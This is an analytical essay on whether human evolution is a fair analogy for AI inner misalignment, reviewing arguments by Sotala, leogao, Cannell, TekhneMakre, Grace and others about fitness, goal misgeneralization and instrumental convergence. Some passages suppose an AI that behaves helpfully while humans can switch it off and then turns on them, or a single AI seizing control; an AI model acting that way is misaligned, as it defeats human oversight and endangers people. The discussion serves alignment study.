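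Sotala's third case, also from the textbook, is a bush that bears many fruits. Some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. The plants with trunks spread until they are mostly shading one another, and they put so many resources into trunks that they produce far less fruit than the bushes did. *Latitudinal effects on crown shape evolution*, a modelling study of trees, likewise finds that the crown shapes that evolve are always far from those that would maximise a tree's net production, because competition for light makes large, resource-intensive trunks necessary. In the bush example, selection favours the same trait throughout, yet average fitness falls. This breaks the textbook rule that selection raises average fitness, which is the popular form of Fisher's fundamental theorem.

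Two replies in the thread limit what we can conclude from these cases. One commenter observed that in game theory, a player who gains at another's expense is still maximising something, so a population of worse-off trees doesn't show that selection had no consistent criterion. Another pointed out that one can redescribe changing traits as a single conditional trait. An animal whose ancestors lived through both cold and warm periods may have evolved the rule "grow long fur if it is cold, and short fur if it is warm", and selection favoured that rule the whole time. In principle, one could write out inclusive fitness as an enormous list of such rules. But no real animal could carry the whole list, because brains and genomes take resources to build and maintain, and unused parts decay.

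### Whether fitness is a single quantity

The philosopher André Ariew and the geneticist Richard Lewontin had argued independently against a single notion of fitness in *The Confusions of Fitness* (2004). They distinguish Darwin's idea of fitness, which explains why some organisms survive by how well their features suit their conditions of life, from the reproductive rates that population geneticists use to calculate how a population's make-up changes. They argue that the two are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale. They also doubt that one formula for reproductive rate could predict which type will increase in every kind of life history.

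Baldini's early breeders, which outgrew late breeders with the same number of offspring, show part of the difficulty. In a shrinking population, the advantage reverses. For example, two asexual types might each leave an average of 0.8 offspring in a lifetime and die after breeding, one at the age of one year and the other at two. Starting with 100 newborns of each type, there would be 64 early breeders and 80 late breeders after two years. Sexual reproduction adds another difficulty. Organisms with one copy of each of two alleles can't take over the population even where they survive best, because when they mate with one another, only half of their offspring have the same combination.

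This supports Sotala against anyone who treats fitness as one well-defined quantity that evolution increases. But it is also awkward for Sotala, because a measure of the strength of selection has to be a definite quantity too. The moth example avoids the problem because it covers a single generation and counts alleles.

People complained that fitness is an empty notion long before the debate about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fitness says that evolutionary theory needs a definition of the term that protects the theory from charges of tautology and triviality. One way to avoid these charges is to treat fitness as something other than the number of offspring an organism actually leaves. On such a definition, a well-camouflaged moth that dies in a storm was still fitter than its neighbours, and the claim that fitter moths tend to leave more young could be false. Jeler,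 in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, describes a split among philosophers on this point. Some define natural selection by differences in fitness of this kind, and others by the causal role of a trait. Sotala's view is close to the second. Biologists and philosophers still do not agree on the nature of natural selection, as Pérez-González and Luque (2025) note in *Natural Selection, Mechanism, and Fitness*. Sotala's claim that the fitter allele wins by definition is correct for the moth table, where one calculates fitness from the copies passed on, but it doesn't settle what biologists must mean by the word.

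### What humans still pursue

If selection favoured particular desires, we can test whether humans have departed from its target by checking whether they still have those desires. Sotala thinks they mostly do. People want sex and children, and they want to look after children, including other people's. They feel sexual jealousy and try to keep their partners from straying. They care about respect and power. Someone who plays computer games is satisfying old desires for stories, company and a feeling of competence.

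*AGI Ruin* attributes much of the break between human behaviour and reproduction to contraception. Sotala replies that a desire for sex was never enough to ensure reproduction, because a newborn needs years of care, a parent who doesn't want a child can kill it by neglect, and humans have always had ways to limit their families. Sotala's evidence comes from *The Anthropology of Childhood*. Among the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, parents killed about a fifth of children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. Foragers, who must carry their young and get little work from them, have smaller families than farmers, whose children soon become useful.

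From this, Sotala infers that selection gave humans many desires and a way of weighing them that responds to circumstances, rather than simply a wish for as many children as possible. Sotala adds a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson that wealth is making modern people more like foragers. If that is right, small families today result from the same weighing process responding to forager-like conditions, and modern contraception only lets people get around the taboos that farming societies developed against infanticide.

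In the comments, the writer Gwern objected that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because it comes after a pregnancy, which is dangerous and takes a lot of energy. Others pointed out that forager populations still replaced themselves, unlike many rich countries today. One reader suspected that the examples of infanticide were cherry-picked.

The forager evidence also can't show that selection favoured something other than surviving offspring. Parents who can carry only one small child may gain from having fewer, like Yudkowsky's animals that lay four large eggs instead of eight small ones. One commenter noted that birds of prey let some of their young starve when prey is scarce. Such limits would be expected if selection favoured surviving offspring. The forager evidence does show that the wish for fewer children isn't new, which refutes the simple story that people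 used to want only sex and babies followed automatically.

Gwern also brought up sperm banks, as Yudkowsky and Soares later did, and pointed out that men reading the thread knew they could father hundreds of children by donating sperm but kept reading instead. Sotala answered that sperm banks did not exist in the ancestral environment, so selection never favoured donating to them, and that no other explanation is needed. This is a good explanation of why people fail to pursue inclusive fitness even when they understand it and have the means, so it does not refute premise 2 of the original argument.

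The two halves of Sotala's argument are also in some tension. The first stresses that selection keeps switching from one trait to another, while the second relies on desires that selection favoured for long enough to make them durable. Both can be true, because selection favours care for one's young in cold and warm climates alike. But it does so because such care leaves more surviving descendants, which is the constant that the first position is based on.

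### AlphaGo and the two versions of the argument

Sotala draws a hopeful lesson for AI, but warns that analogies are unreliable and that there are more direct arguments for worry. An engineer who trains a model to classify pictures does not keep changing what counts as a correct answer. Training an AI to care about human values would therefore resemble selecting humans to care about their children, which they have continued to do even as their abilities have grown enormously. An AI's care for human values might last even better, because human parents have many other desires that compete with care for their children.

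leogao agreed with most of the biology, called "IGF is the objective" a sloppy shorthand, and still thought the comparison with inner misalignment was reasonable. A changing criterion is unlike training on a fixed set of pictures, but it is normal in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, and especially when it learns against opponents that are learning too. leogao's example was AlphaGo, the program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against versions of itself. A tactic might bring rewards early on because weak opponents can't answer it, and stop bringing them once the opponents learn to defend.

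Sotala replied that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning and only its tactics changed, whereas the bacterial cycle seemed more like a program rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. leogao answered that winning positions also vary with the opponent, just as what it takes to survive and reproduce varies with the dangers in the environment, and compared encircling more territory to having more children.

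leogao has the better of this exchange. Making a toxin is a tactic, and the bacteria that gain are the ones that leave more copies, with or without it. The equivalent of rewarding a loss would be a stage at which leaving fewer copies made a type more common, and no stage of the cycle is like that. Sotala had another point, which survives. AlphaGo's rewards pushed it consistently towards one kind of result that it could represent, whereas humans received a mixture of motives, some of them closely tied to offspring and others, such as the wish to make great art, only distantly. leogao suspected that AlphaGo also contained a heap of separate drives for separate situations. Sotala expected the same, but thought that training would have bent all of them towards victory.

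Another supporter of Sotala described IGF as a misleadingly simple shorthand for whatever traits are currently spreading. A sceptic asked why the objective in machine learning should count as any more real. Each step of training follows only the loss on the current batch of data, much as selection spreads whatever traits do well in the current environment. But engineers write down the loss in advance and can keep it fixed, although that doesn't guarantee that the model learns to pursue it.

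After considering leogao's first comment, Sotala separated two versions of the argument from evolution. In the weak version, selection favoured certain behaviours because they raised fitness, and those behaviours continue even though their effects have changed. An AI trained to do X in one setting may therefore stop achieving X when the setting changes enough. Sotala fully accepts this version. In the strong version, humans have abandoned what evolution selected them for, so there is good reason to expect an AI to depart unrecognisably from its training goal. Sotala rejects this version because humans still act on the desires they inherited, and have mainly changed how they weigh those desires and what forms the desires take.

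Some writers do hold something close to the strong version. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates two claims. The modest one is that people trade IGF off against other things. The more controversial one is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way human values include IGF, the future would not be particularly good.

leogao did not think the strong version was necessary, and called the weak one the "only and sufficient" argument for inner misalignment and a sharp left turn. The reason is that drives differ in how closely they specify behaviour. Blinking is hardly more than a reflex. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death specify almost nothing, and leave people to work out what to do. When knowledge or technology changes, such drives can suddenly produce actions that nobody has taken before. For most of history, nobody could do much about smallpox, and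 an observer might have thought that humans had no wish to eradicate diseases. Then they eradicated it, out of motives they had always had. An AI could likewise help people for as long as they were able to switch it off, and do something terrible afterwards, without any change in what it wanted.

Sotala agreed that abstract drives can lead to very unfamiliar behaviour, but denied that this amounts to a sharp left turn in values. Ancient people hated disease and would have cheered the doctors who ended smallpox. Pacific islanders made long voyages of exploration, and modern readers can understand the motives of Homer's characters. A tribal warrior might despise office life, but could perhaps come to accept it after finding that it offers other ways to gain love and respect. Sotala thought people would generally be happy with the result if AI systems carried their drives into new situations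 in this way.

Sotala and leogao judge by different standards. Sotala asks whether earlier humans would recognise the motives of later ones, while leogao asks whether those motives still produce the results that selection once favoured them for. A developer who wants a particular result from an AI is in the same position as selection. If the system's motives were wrong from the start, knowing that they had never changed would do little to reassure the developer. Sotala's optimism therefore depends on training having instilled the right motive.

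An experiment discussed in the thread shows how hard that can be to check. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese that was always in the upper right of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the upper right. One of Sotala's supporters considered this highly consistent, since training had reinforced movements towards that corner and the mouse kept making them. The supporter argued that one should predict a system's behaviour from the actions that training reinforced, and pointed out that in a standard learning algorithm the reward only scales the size of each adjustment. But while the cheese stayed in the corner, the same movements fitted both the goal of reaching the cheese and the goal of reaching the corner, so the researchers could not have told from the reinforced actions which goal the mouse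 had.

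## The view that the target is the spread of a species or of life

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell judges evolution's success or failure by the number of copies of the genes that define the human species. On this view, whether people eat and have sex for the sake of their genes matters only if it affects that number. Cannell accuses Soares of the "naive engineer fallacy", which is to criticise one detail of a design while ignoring how well the design performs.

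Cannell sets the scale so that a typical species of great ape would score 1, which counts as a mild success. Humans score over 10,000, and Cannell thinks their score has probably risen faster than that of any species before them. Cannell holds that the exact definition of the score doesn't matter, because humans would do well on any reasonable one.

Cannell cares about the comparison with zero, which on this scale means extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that misaligned AI would kill everyone, which would be a zero for humanity. If human evolution were a precedent for that, the growth of human intelligence should have brought the genes' score close to zero, for instance by leading people to stop having children. Cannell points out that the conditions in which human desires evolved ended about 10,000 years ago, and that the human population has grown enormously since then. This is the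 best evidence on Cannell's side, because it shows that the species has not dwindled even though people have long been acting on old desires in unfamiliar conditions.

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, the dialogue with TekhneMakre, Cannell writes the argument in symbols. Let E(W) be the score of a state of the world W by evolution's standard, and B(W) its score by the standards of human brains. People have spent thousands of years pushing the world towards what B favours, so

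W<sub>T</sub> = opt(W<sub>0</sub>, B), and E(W<sub>T</sub>) is large,

where W<sub>0</sub> is the world at the start and W<sub>T</sub> is the world today. Cannell concludes that any mismatch between E and B has done little harm. This does follow for the harm so far, if one accepts a count of genes as E. It does not follow that B resembles E, because pursuing one thing can produce a great deal of another.

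People also disagree about how high a score must be to count as success. One commenter guessed that the future would reach about 1 per cent of the highest value possible by evolution's standard, and called that a failure. Cannell replied that nobody says a person with 100 billion dollars has failed at getting rich, even though the greatest attainable fortune might be 100 trillion. That is a fair answer to anyone who equates misalignment with extinction. But Cannell would also count it a partial success if only a few million humans survived, in biological bodies or in detailed simulations. Soares's more controversial claim in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* is that the future would not be particularly good, which could easily be true of a future with a few million survivors.

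### Failed individuals and aligned populations

Cannell accepts that many people pass up chances to have children, but regards such failures as part of how selection searches. Many variants compete in a population at once, and most of them lose. If every member of a species reproduced at the same rate, there would be no selection. In many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce. Among humans, Cannell estimates that more than half of women do, but perhaps fewer than half of men.

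TekhneMakre answered that it matters whether an individual could have reproduced by trying. A stag that loses every fight for a mate was trying and failed, while a couple who could raise a child but decide against it were not trying. Cannell replied that choosing not to reproduce and dying young are just failures of different organs. Cannell is right about selection, which removes the genes either way. But TekhneMakre's distinction matters for the argument about AI, which concerns what a selection process puts into the minds it produces, because the reason for a failure is evidence about that.

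Cannell also argues that a brain, which runs on about 20 watts, could not work out the genetic consequences of everything it does, so a collection of good proxies serves the genes better than explicit calculation would. The proxies overlap, so one can fail without ruining the whole. Cannell adds that some people do aim at descendants, such as noble families preoccupied with their bloodlines and a Sumerian who lived for the success of children and kin. If the other mechanisms failed too often, the genes behind such motives would spread.

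An opponent in the thread accepted that selection might eventually do this, but doubted that it would have time, because people's way of life is changing much faster than genes can spread. The examples are also weaker than they look. Cannell offers Elon Musk as someone likely to have many descendants without consciously trying to, but TekhneMakre asks how many more Musk could have by donating sperm.

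Cannell's most interesting argument is that a population can be perfectly aligned even when nearly every member is almost completely misaligned. A simple model of averaging shows how this could happen. Treat each person's aims as an arrow of length 1, and the target as a direction. An arrow that points straight at the target has an alignment of 1, and one at right angles to it has an alignment of 0. Suppose each arrow has a part of length 0.1 pointing towards the target, and the rest points in a random direction at right angles to it. Each person then has an alignment of 0.1. In the average of N people's arrows, the part towards the target stays at 0.1, while the random parts mostly cancel and shrink to about 1/√N. The average of 100 people has an alignment of about 0.71, and the average of 10,000 has an alignment of about 0.995.

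The cancellation works only if people depart from the target in unrelated ways. Suppose instead that everyone also has a part of length 0.3 pointing towards comfort. Averaging doesn't remove that part, so the alignment of even an enormous population can't exceed 0.1 ÷ √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. Many human departures from reproduction are shared like this, such as a taste for sweetness and a wish for sex without pregnancy. Cannell expects the departures of AI systems to cancel because each would depart mostly by seeking power for itself, which would set the systems against one another. That is a guess about AI, and human evolution does little to support it.

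Cannell accepts that averaging gives no protection if a single AI takes over the world, and compares this to one medieval person remaking the world by magic. Cannell gives a 50 to 90 per cent probability that the remade world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness, which leaves a large risk of disaster. In the comments on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a reader asked about a lone superintelligent AI that cared about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about maximising descendants. Cannell replied that this would not be a success in expectation. So even on Cannell's account, evolution "solved alignment" only for populations in which no individual gains control, and the lesson for AI depends on whether power stays divided.

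### General Evolution and Lineage Evolution

Cannell and TekhneMakre could agree on all the facts about human numbers and still disagree, because they mean different things by "evolution" and "humans". As TekhneMakre understands the dispute, Cannell compares humanity as a whole with General Evolution, the tendency of things that copy themselves to become common, while Soares compares individual people with Lineage Evolution, the selection along their own species' ancestry.

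TekhneMakre argues for Lineage Evolution on the grounds that it accounts for nearly all the selection between variants that built the human brain. By the same reasoning, TekhneMakre holds that an AI's aims should be compared with the criterion that engineers or their algorithms use day to day to decide which changes to keep. That criterion need not match everything the engineers ultimately want.

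Cannell answered with an analogy from business. Most innovation in a large corporation may come from competition inside it, but the corporation still optimises for profit. Cannell concluded that where selection took place is irrelevant, unless it changes what the correct target is and humans score badly on that target. But a corporation has managers who can reward the winners of internal competition according to how much they add to its profits. Alleles compete without any such manager, as shown by gene A, which spreads while it shrinks its species. Selection between species might partly fill that role, but Cannell's argument requires it to have been strong.

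TekhneMakre concluded that General Evolution is so weak as a designer that alignment with it hardly means anything. A reader of the dialogue argued more bluntly that natural selection will continue whatever people do, so nobody can be misaligned with it. If that is right, the size of the human population can't be evidence of success by its standard either, because no outcome would have counted as failure.

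This is close to TekhneMakre's complaint that Cannell looked at an extreme result and then declared that evolution was searching for it. Cannell invites the complaint with a footnote advising readers to distrust any definition of evolutionary success that would not rank today's most flourishing species first, which uses the outcome to set the standard. But Cannell also says that failure would have meant species dying out at about the time they acquired culture and technology. That makes the claim testable and answers the charge that it rules out misalignment by definition.

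This test is easy to pass, though, since every species alive today has avoided extinction, including many with no motives at all. The argument therefore has to rest either on how high humans score, which depends on what one counts, or on evidence that intelligent species could easily have died out and did not.

### The missing ruins

Cannell does offer evidence of the second kind. If intelligence often made species lose interest in reproducing, we should find traces of intelligent species that died out, such as cities built by early relatives of elephants or the remains of a whale civilisation, but nobody has found any.

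The survival of an observer's own species is weak evidence about the odds of survival, because nobody can observe from a species that has died out. Even if 99 in every 100 intelligent species lost interest in reproduction and disappeared, anyone who later looked back on that danger would belong to one of the survivors. Cannell concedes this and therefore bases the argument on other species. If an elephant civilisation had died out, humans could still have evolved and found its ruins.

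This gets around the observer problem, but it works only if there were other cases to observe. Suppose n earlier species reached human-like intelligence, and each had a probability q of dying out as a result. The probability that none of them did is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. If n is 10 and q is one half, that is about one in a thousand, so the lack of ruins would be strong evidence that q is lower. If n is 0, the probability is 1 whatever q is.

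Earth also has no living civilisation of whales or dinosaur descendants. If other species had become intelligent and flourished, as Cannell thinks humans have, they should be at least as easy to notice as ruins. The simplest explanation is that no other species got that far, which leaves humans as the only case.

A comment in the thread lists three possible explanations for the missing ruins. Misalignment may be rare. It may be common among intelligent species, while intelligence itself is rare. Or intelligence may usually lead a species beyond biology, so that the transition happens only once and humans are the ones going through it. The commenter suspects a combination of the last two, both of which count against Cannell's conclusion.

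Cannell suggests in a footnote that observer selection might also count in favour of success. A successful species may later run many simulations of its own history, and most observers of that history would then be in those simulations. This argument depends on several assumptions about simulated people that fossil evidence could not confirm.

### Existence as the target

The researcher Katja Grace goes further and argues that natural selection, in its broadest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, not just genes. Things that come into being, last a long time and cause copies of themselves do especially well. Ideas that stay in people's minds, tools that people can copy, and even rocks at the bottoms of mountains are also favoured.

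Rich people who keep dogs when they could have fifty children are not failing badly by this standard. Grace thinks humanity, or at least some important part of it, has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other stars and galaxies. Grace finds this surprising because urges that worked in 200,000 BC might have been expected to stop working by 2023, and because very few kinds of thing could take over the universe. Grace grants that people are not trying for this as hard as they could and may well wreck their chances. Most of the success is still in the future, so Grace cannot use Cannell's defence, which relies only on history.

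Gwern replied that this view was group selectionism with the word "existence" added. Selection favours relative fitness, so it will favour individuals who drive their group to extinction as long as their share of the group rises. Gwern pointed to Yudkowsky's "Frodo gene" from *Evolving to Extinction*, which becomes rarer each time it saves the species, and added that no term in the Price equation rewards total existence.

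Many evolutionary theorists consider this a serious accusation. Tooby (2023), in *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, describes group selectionism as a disaster that reached well beyond biology. One example is the anthropologist Marvin Harris's early theory that cultural group selection had produced warfare and male supremacy as a form of population control. Tooby calls the replacement of such ideas with selection between genes the most important advance in evolutionary biology since Darwin.

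The accusation only partly fits Grace. Wynne-Edwards claimed that animals have evolved to hold back from breeding for the good of the group, which requires a mechanism that can outweigh selection between individuals. Grace's claim that the world is full of things that are good at existing requires no such mechanism. But Gwern's objection does apply when Grace says that natural selection made humans *for* existing, because that is a claim about what shaped them.

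Gwern's point about the Price equation also needs qualifying. The Gaia hypothesis treats life on Earth and its surroundings as one self-regulating system. Critics say that natural selection needs a population whose members reproduce, while Gaia is a single thing that only persists. Bourrat (2023), in *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia*, uses the Price equation to argue that the hypothesis can still fit within a Darwinian framework.

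A simpler case shows how the equation can cover things that last without reproducing. Suppose a hillside has 50 hard boulders and 50 soft ones. After a long period, 90 per cent of the hard ones and 60 per cent of the soft ones remain. If we count each surviving boulder as the single offspring of its earlier self, average fitness is 0.75. If z is 1 for hard boulders and 0 for soft ones, the covariance of fitness with z is 0.075, and the change in the average of z is 0.075 ÷ 0.75 = 0.1. The share of hard boulders therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which matches a direct count of 45 hard and 30 soft.

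So Grace is right that persistence alone can produce a kind of selection. But the number of boulders has fallen from 100 to 75, and the equation gives the rise in the share of hard ones with no bonus or penalty for that loss, so Gwern is right about total existence. No amount of this sorting would turn a boulder into something as intricate as an eye, because surviving boulders do not pass on small improvements to new boulders.

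Another reader separated the claim that humanity as a whole is aligned with selection for existence from the claim that most individual people are. The first is nearly trivial, because humanity is an evolving population. The second is doubtful, because although many people want to leave lasting music, mausoleums or children, this is usually one desire among many and often a way to gain status. The reader added that if existence is interpreted broadly enough, almost any process succeeds at it, since the universe is heading for a heat death that will last extremely long.

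The same problem arises for the spread of life. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* takes the total rate at which DNA replicates on Earth as the broadest measure, and guesses that human activity has raised it rapidly, even though humans may doom DNA in the long run. Commenters on Cannell's post argued about a much older case, when early organisms evolved photosynthesis and released oxygen that destroyed most life on Earth. One called this a catastrophe for most of the lineages alive at the time, while another saw only a dip, followed by a great increase in diversity and complexity.

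Both are reasonable descriptions of the same event at different scales. But people who worry about AI fear for humans, who would be in the position of the lineages the oxygen killed. A reader of Grace's post noted that the argument from existence would support predicting that AI will eventually be very good at surviving. It gives no reason to think that AI will do what its makers want.

### Survival as a means to other ends

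Another objection applies to both Grace and Cannell. Survival, resources and technology are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals tend to seek them. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. One of Grace's readers argued that it is no surprise that people want to survive and colonise the galaxy, because these are instrumental goals of this kind. The reader would be far more optimistic about AI if its makers needed it only to pursue something it would have found useful anyway.

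TekhneMakre makes the same objection to Cannell's count of genes. People develop technology for their own reasons, technology gives them power, and for the time being that power leads to more copies of human DNA. To find out what people want, one has to look at what they do when they no longer need such means. Suppose there were three intelligent species, and one wanted descendants, another glory and the third comfort. All three would grow food, cure diseases and defend their land, and all three might become numerous. An observer couldn't tell them apart by their numbers until they were rich and safe. Then the first would go on having children and the others might not.

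Cannell objected to TekhneMakre's use of "temporarily" to describe the extra copies, because it assumes that disaster is coming. But TekhneMakre's argument works without the word. Even if the human population stayed high forever, that would show only that human desires were compatible with many copies of the genes.

Cannell could reply that compatibility is enough, since a species that flourishes by accident still flourishes. It has been enough for human genes so far, because nobody has found a way to have more people without more human DNA. But an AI could pursue many goals without needing more humans, or any at all, so its success would not automatically mean that humans flourish.

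### Forecasts and circularity

Much of the case against Cannell concerns things that have not happened. Commenters suggested that people might rewrite their own genes, move their minds onto computers, or accidentally wipe themselves out. Cannell calls such arguments circular because they use a prediction of disaster to show that evolution failed to align humans, then use that failure to support the prediction. Cannell holds that a rational mind updates its beliefs only on what it has observed, not on its own forecasts.

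This is a good objection to anyone who reasons in that circle, but TekhneMakre relies on what people already intend. Some people, including TekhneMakre, openly hope to leave biology behind, and "our stated and felt intentions" are historical evidence about what they want. Another commenter asked Cannell to imagine that researchers could read an AI's internal states and saw that it was plotting to kill them. They would then have hard evidence while they were all still alive. Cannell agreed that such observations would be valid evidence, and it is difficult to see why people's declared plans should not also be some evidence.

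Those plans may not be representative, since people who discuss AI online are a small and unusual group. Cannell gives their opinions about the future little weight, comparing them with what people in 1900 thought about 2023. But Cannell also hoped that humans would eventually break their tie to reproduction, because otherwise life would be "just be fruitful and multiply, forever". When another participant called this hope an example of misalignment, Cannell answered that one person is not a species.

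A reader of the dialogue in turn accused Cannell of circularity. If the danger from AI is real, the reader argued, humans are doing a bad job of securing their own survival, so calling them a success assumes that the danger is not real. This criticism is too strong against Cannell's score, which covers only the past, but fairer against the lesson Cannell draws from it.

*Clarifying the Darwinian Honeymoon*, an essay on why human progress so far may be weak evidence about the future, gives a more careful version of the doubt. It argues that when competition produces ever more complex systems, their growth at first benefits whatever kind of agent is dominant, because the easiest way to keep growing is to give that agent what it wants. The same growth eventually produces a competitor. AI could hardly have appeared in thirteenth-century Europe, since the growth needed to build it would first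 have made humans richer and more powerful. Chickens became more numerous and better fed as human societies grew, before people industrialized farming and put them into factory farms. A dominant kind of agent should therefore be doing unusually well shortly before something displaces it. The essay argues that we would expect to see human success whether or not AI later displaces humans, and it does not predict that AI will.

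Suppose someone starts out thinking human success is as likely to last as to end soon. If today's population was equally probable in both cases, the odds stay even, however large the population is. If it was twice as probable given that success will last, the odds become two to one in favor of lasting. Cannell is right that only observations should change the odds, but the size of the human score does not determine how much they should change.

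Cannell also answers that a move away from biology might not be a loss for the genes. In Cannell's view, DNA matters for its information, not its molecule, and future computers might run simulations of human ancestors that contain enormous quantities of that information. An opponent objected that if "DNA" can mean so much, almost any future could be interpreted as a success for evolution. We can't tell from the past which of them is right, because until very recently the information and the molecule were always found together.

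## The view that the record fixes no single target

The dispute over whether "DNA" means a molecule or the information in it is one case of a more general problem, which a commenter describes under Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection*. A learning algorithm that rewarded genes for the number of future copies of them in physical DNA would have produced exactly the history of life so far. So would one that also counted copies in accurate computer simulations, one that counted copies in any format that works the way DNA does, or one that rewarded things of every kind for lasting and spreading. The commenter thinks the list could go on forever.

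These rules disagree only about situations that have never arisen. People's descendants might store their genes in XNA, a name for artificial molecules that can carry genetic information as DNA does. They might live as simulations, or leave behind AI systems that share their values and no people at all. The rules score these futures as follows:

| Supposed target | Same genes in XNA | Simulated people with simulated DNA | AI successors and no people |
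|---|---|---|---|
| Gene copies in physical DNA | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Gene copies in physical DNA or accurate simulations | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Gene copies in anything that works like DNA | Success | Success | Failure |
| Things that last and spread | Success | Success | Success |

If ten trillion people lived with XNA in place of DNA in their cells, humanity would score the same as if it were extinct on a count of physical DNA, but higher than ever before on a count of genes in any format.

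TurnTrout, a commenter on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, calls this an identifiability problem, meaning that the data fit two hypotheses equally well and more data of the same kind would not help. If two rules reward the same genes at every step, evolutionary history is equally probable under both, so billions of years of it give no evidence for one over the other.

New kinds of evidence would not settle the matter either. Evolution is a harder case than the simulated mouse that learned to run to the upper right of a maze. Researchers learned something about the mouse by moving the cheese, because something in its network steers it to the corner. The equivalent experiment for evolution would be to give people XNA and wait. Selection would then act on XNA, just as it acts on viruses that store their genes in RNA. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* reports that the AI researcher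 Dan Hendrycks even expects natural selection to act on AI systems and give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. But selection's ability to act on a new material doesn't show whether the change of material is a success for the process that produced humans. Nothing in natural selection represents a future without DNA, so the experiment could not reveal a hidden preference about it.

Some of Grace's readers still thought they knew evolution's target. One wrote that, by evolution's standard, building an AI successor is far better than fathering a thousand children, and that it would be better for a person to have all their genes replaced with better ones, even if the person objected. History contains no such successors or replacements, so the reader reached this ranking by first choosing the broadest rule. Another reader thought persistence was the most natural description of what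 selection favours, but admitted that it is unclear what makes a thing at one time "the same" as a thing at a later time. This uncertainty matters because people who worry about AI successors want to know whether those successors would continue humanity or replace it.

Soares grants in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that it is nonsense to ask whether evolution would have wanted many descendants or many copies of the genome. But he says this is no comfort, because an AI might likewise notice that human wishes have several interpretations and carry on regardless. Unlike natural selection, though, people can object when an AI adopts an interpretation they dislike, and they can change its training while they still control it.

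The record rules out many targets without narrowing them to one. In the past, the genes that gained a larger share of their population were often not the ones that would have made the species grow fastest. For example, genes for having sons spread when males are scarce, even though a mostly female population would grow faster. Biologists can therefore test which description fits the selection that shaped humans. In the ancestors of humans, however, genetic information never separated from DNA. TekhneMakre's reason for comparing AI training with Lineage Evolution, the selection along humans' own line of descent, can therefore help to choose between genes and species, but not between DNA and XNA.

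The commenter who drew up the list of rules thinks it is pointless to look for the one that captures the true essence of natural selection, and more useful to ask which best matches the situation of programmers developing a powerful AI. The commenter thinks none matches it well enough to teach much, except that inner misalignment is not completely impossible.

### The molecule and the trait

The record does rule out one target, the number of DNA molecules. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a forum post, distinguishes a molecular gene, a stretch of DNA that a cell transcribes into a working RNA molecule, from a Mendelian gene, a unit of heredity. It argues that selection acts on Mendelian genes. DNA takes up a very small part of most animals' resources, so they could easily carry several spare copies of their genome in every cell. If selection favored having more DNA molecules, this would be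 an enormous advantage. Yet organisms generally make no more copies than they need, and human red blood cells get rid of their nuclei.

Suppose half of an asexual population consists of normal organisms, which leave 2 offspring each. The other half consists of mutants with ten times as much DNA, and copying it slightly reduces their reproduction, to 1.99 offspring each. The mutants start with 91 per cent of the population's DNA. But the ratio of mutants to normal organisms falls by half a per cent every generation, and after 1,000 generations the mutants make up only 0.7 per cent of the population and have about 6 per cent of the DNA. The extra DNA did not help the mutants spread, because it did not increase their number of offspring.

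A laboratory can likewise copy a person's DNA until it fills a jar, but the DNA in the jar produces no descendants. Most people's lack of interest in such a jar is therefore no evidence that they have departed from what selection favoured. A commenter on the post made the same point about an organism spraying its DNA everywhere, which selection would favour only where the surroundings helped the DNA produce more of the organism. The post notes borderline cases, such as viruses and transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to other places in a genome. Offspring can inherit the extra copies of a transposable element, so those copies do count.

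*The Evolution Argument Sucks* uses this distinction to argue that humans are partly aligned with selection. It quotes a claim that people may care about passing on some of their traits but not about genes specifically, and replies that passing on traits is the same thing as propagating one's genes. Most people want a future with many people who resemble them in body and behaviour, so on this view they want their genes to spread.

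The argument doesn't distinguish traits in general from traits that vary, which are the only ones selection can act on. Nearly everyone is born with two legs and the ability to learn a language, so wanting future people to have them too favours nobody's alleles over anyone else's. That wish corresponds to the survival of the species. Someone who wanted a larger share of the gene pool would want their own distinctive variants to displace other people's, and few people seem to want that. TekhneMakre says in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* that the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of one person, even TekhneMakre, is revolting.

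The word "trait" is also imprecise. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes, but a shark's genes don't spread when dolphins multiply, so resemblance counts as passing on a trait only if it comes by descent. Suppose some parents let a clinic write a new genome for their child from scratch, in XNA, so that the child is healthier but still takes after them. The resemblance would be deliberate, but it would come through a designer rather than inheritance. The child could count as either a success or a failure at passing on traits, and no earlier case determines which.

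A reader of *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* thought that the phrase "inclusive genetic fitness" had a related ambiguity, because it confused the inclusive fitness of organisms with the frequencies of genes. Genes can become common without building bodies that want them to, so the reader saw nothing controversial in the fact that humans don't want their genes to become common. Cannell answered that selection exerts immense pressure on behaviour to serve inclusive fitness. Both can be right, because pressure on what an animal does affects what it wants only so far as its wants change its behaviour. An ant, for example, can help its sisters without wanting anything for its genes.

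### Selection-misalignment and values-misalignment

If the evolutionary record leaves the target partly open, it would help if the argument about AI didn't need one. TekhneMakre gave up the idea that evolution has a utility function and ended up agreeing with Cannell that it makes little sense to call humans misaligned with evolution, but for a different reason. Cannell thinks humans have done very well by evolution's standard, while TekhneMakre now thinks evolution has no standard of the relevant kind.

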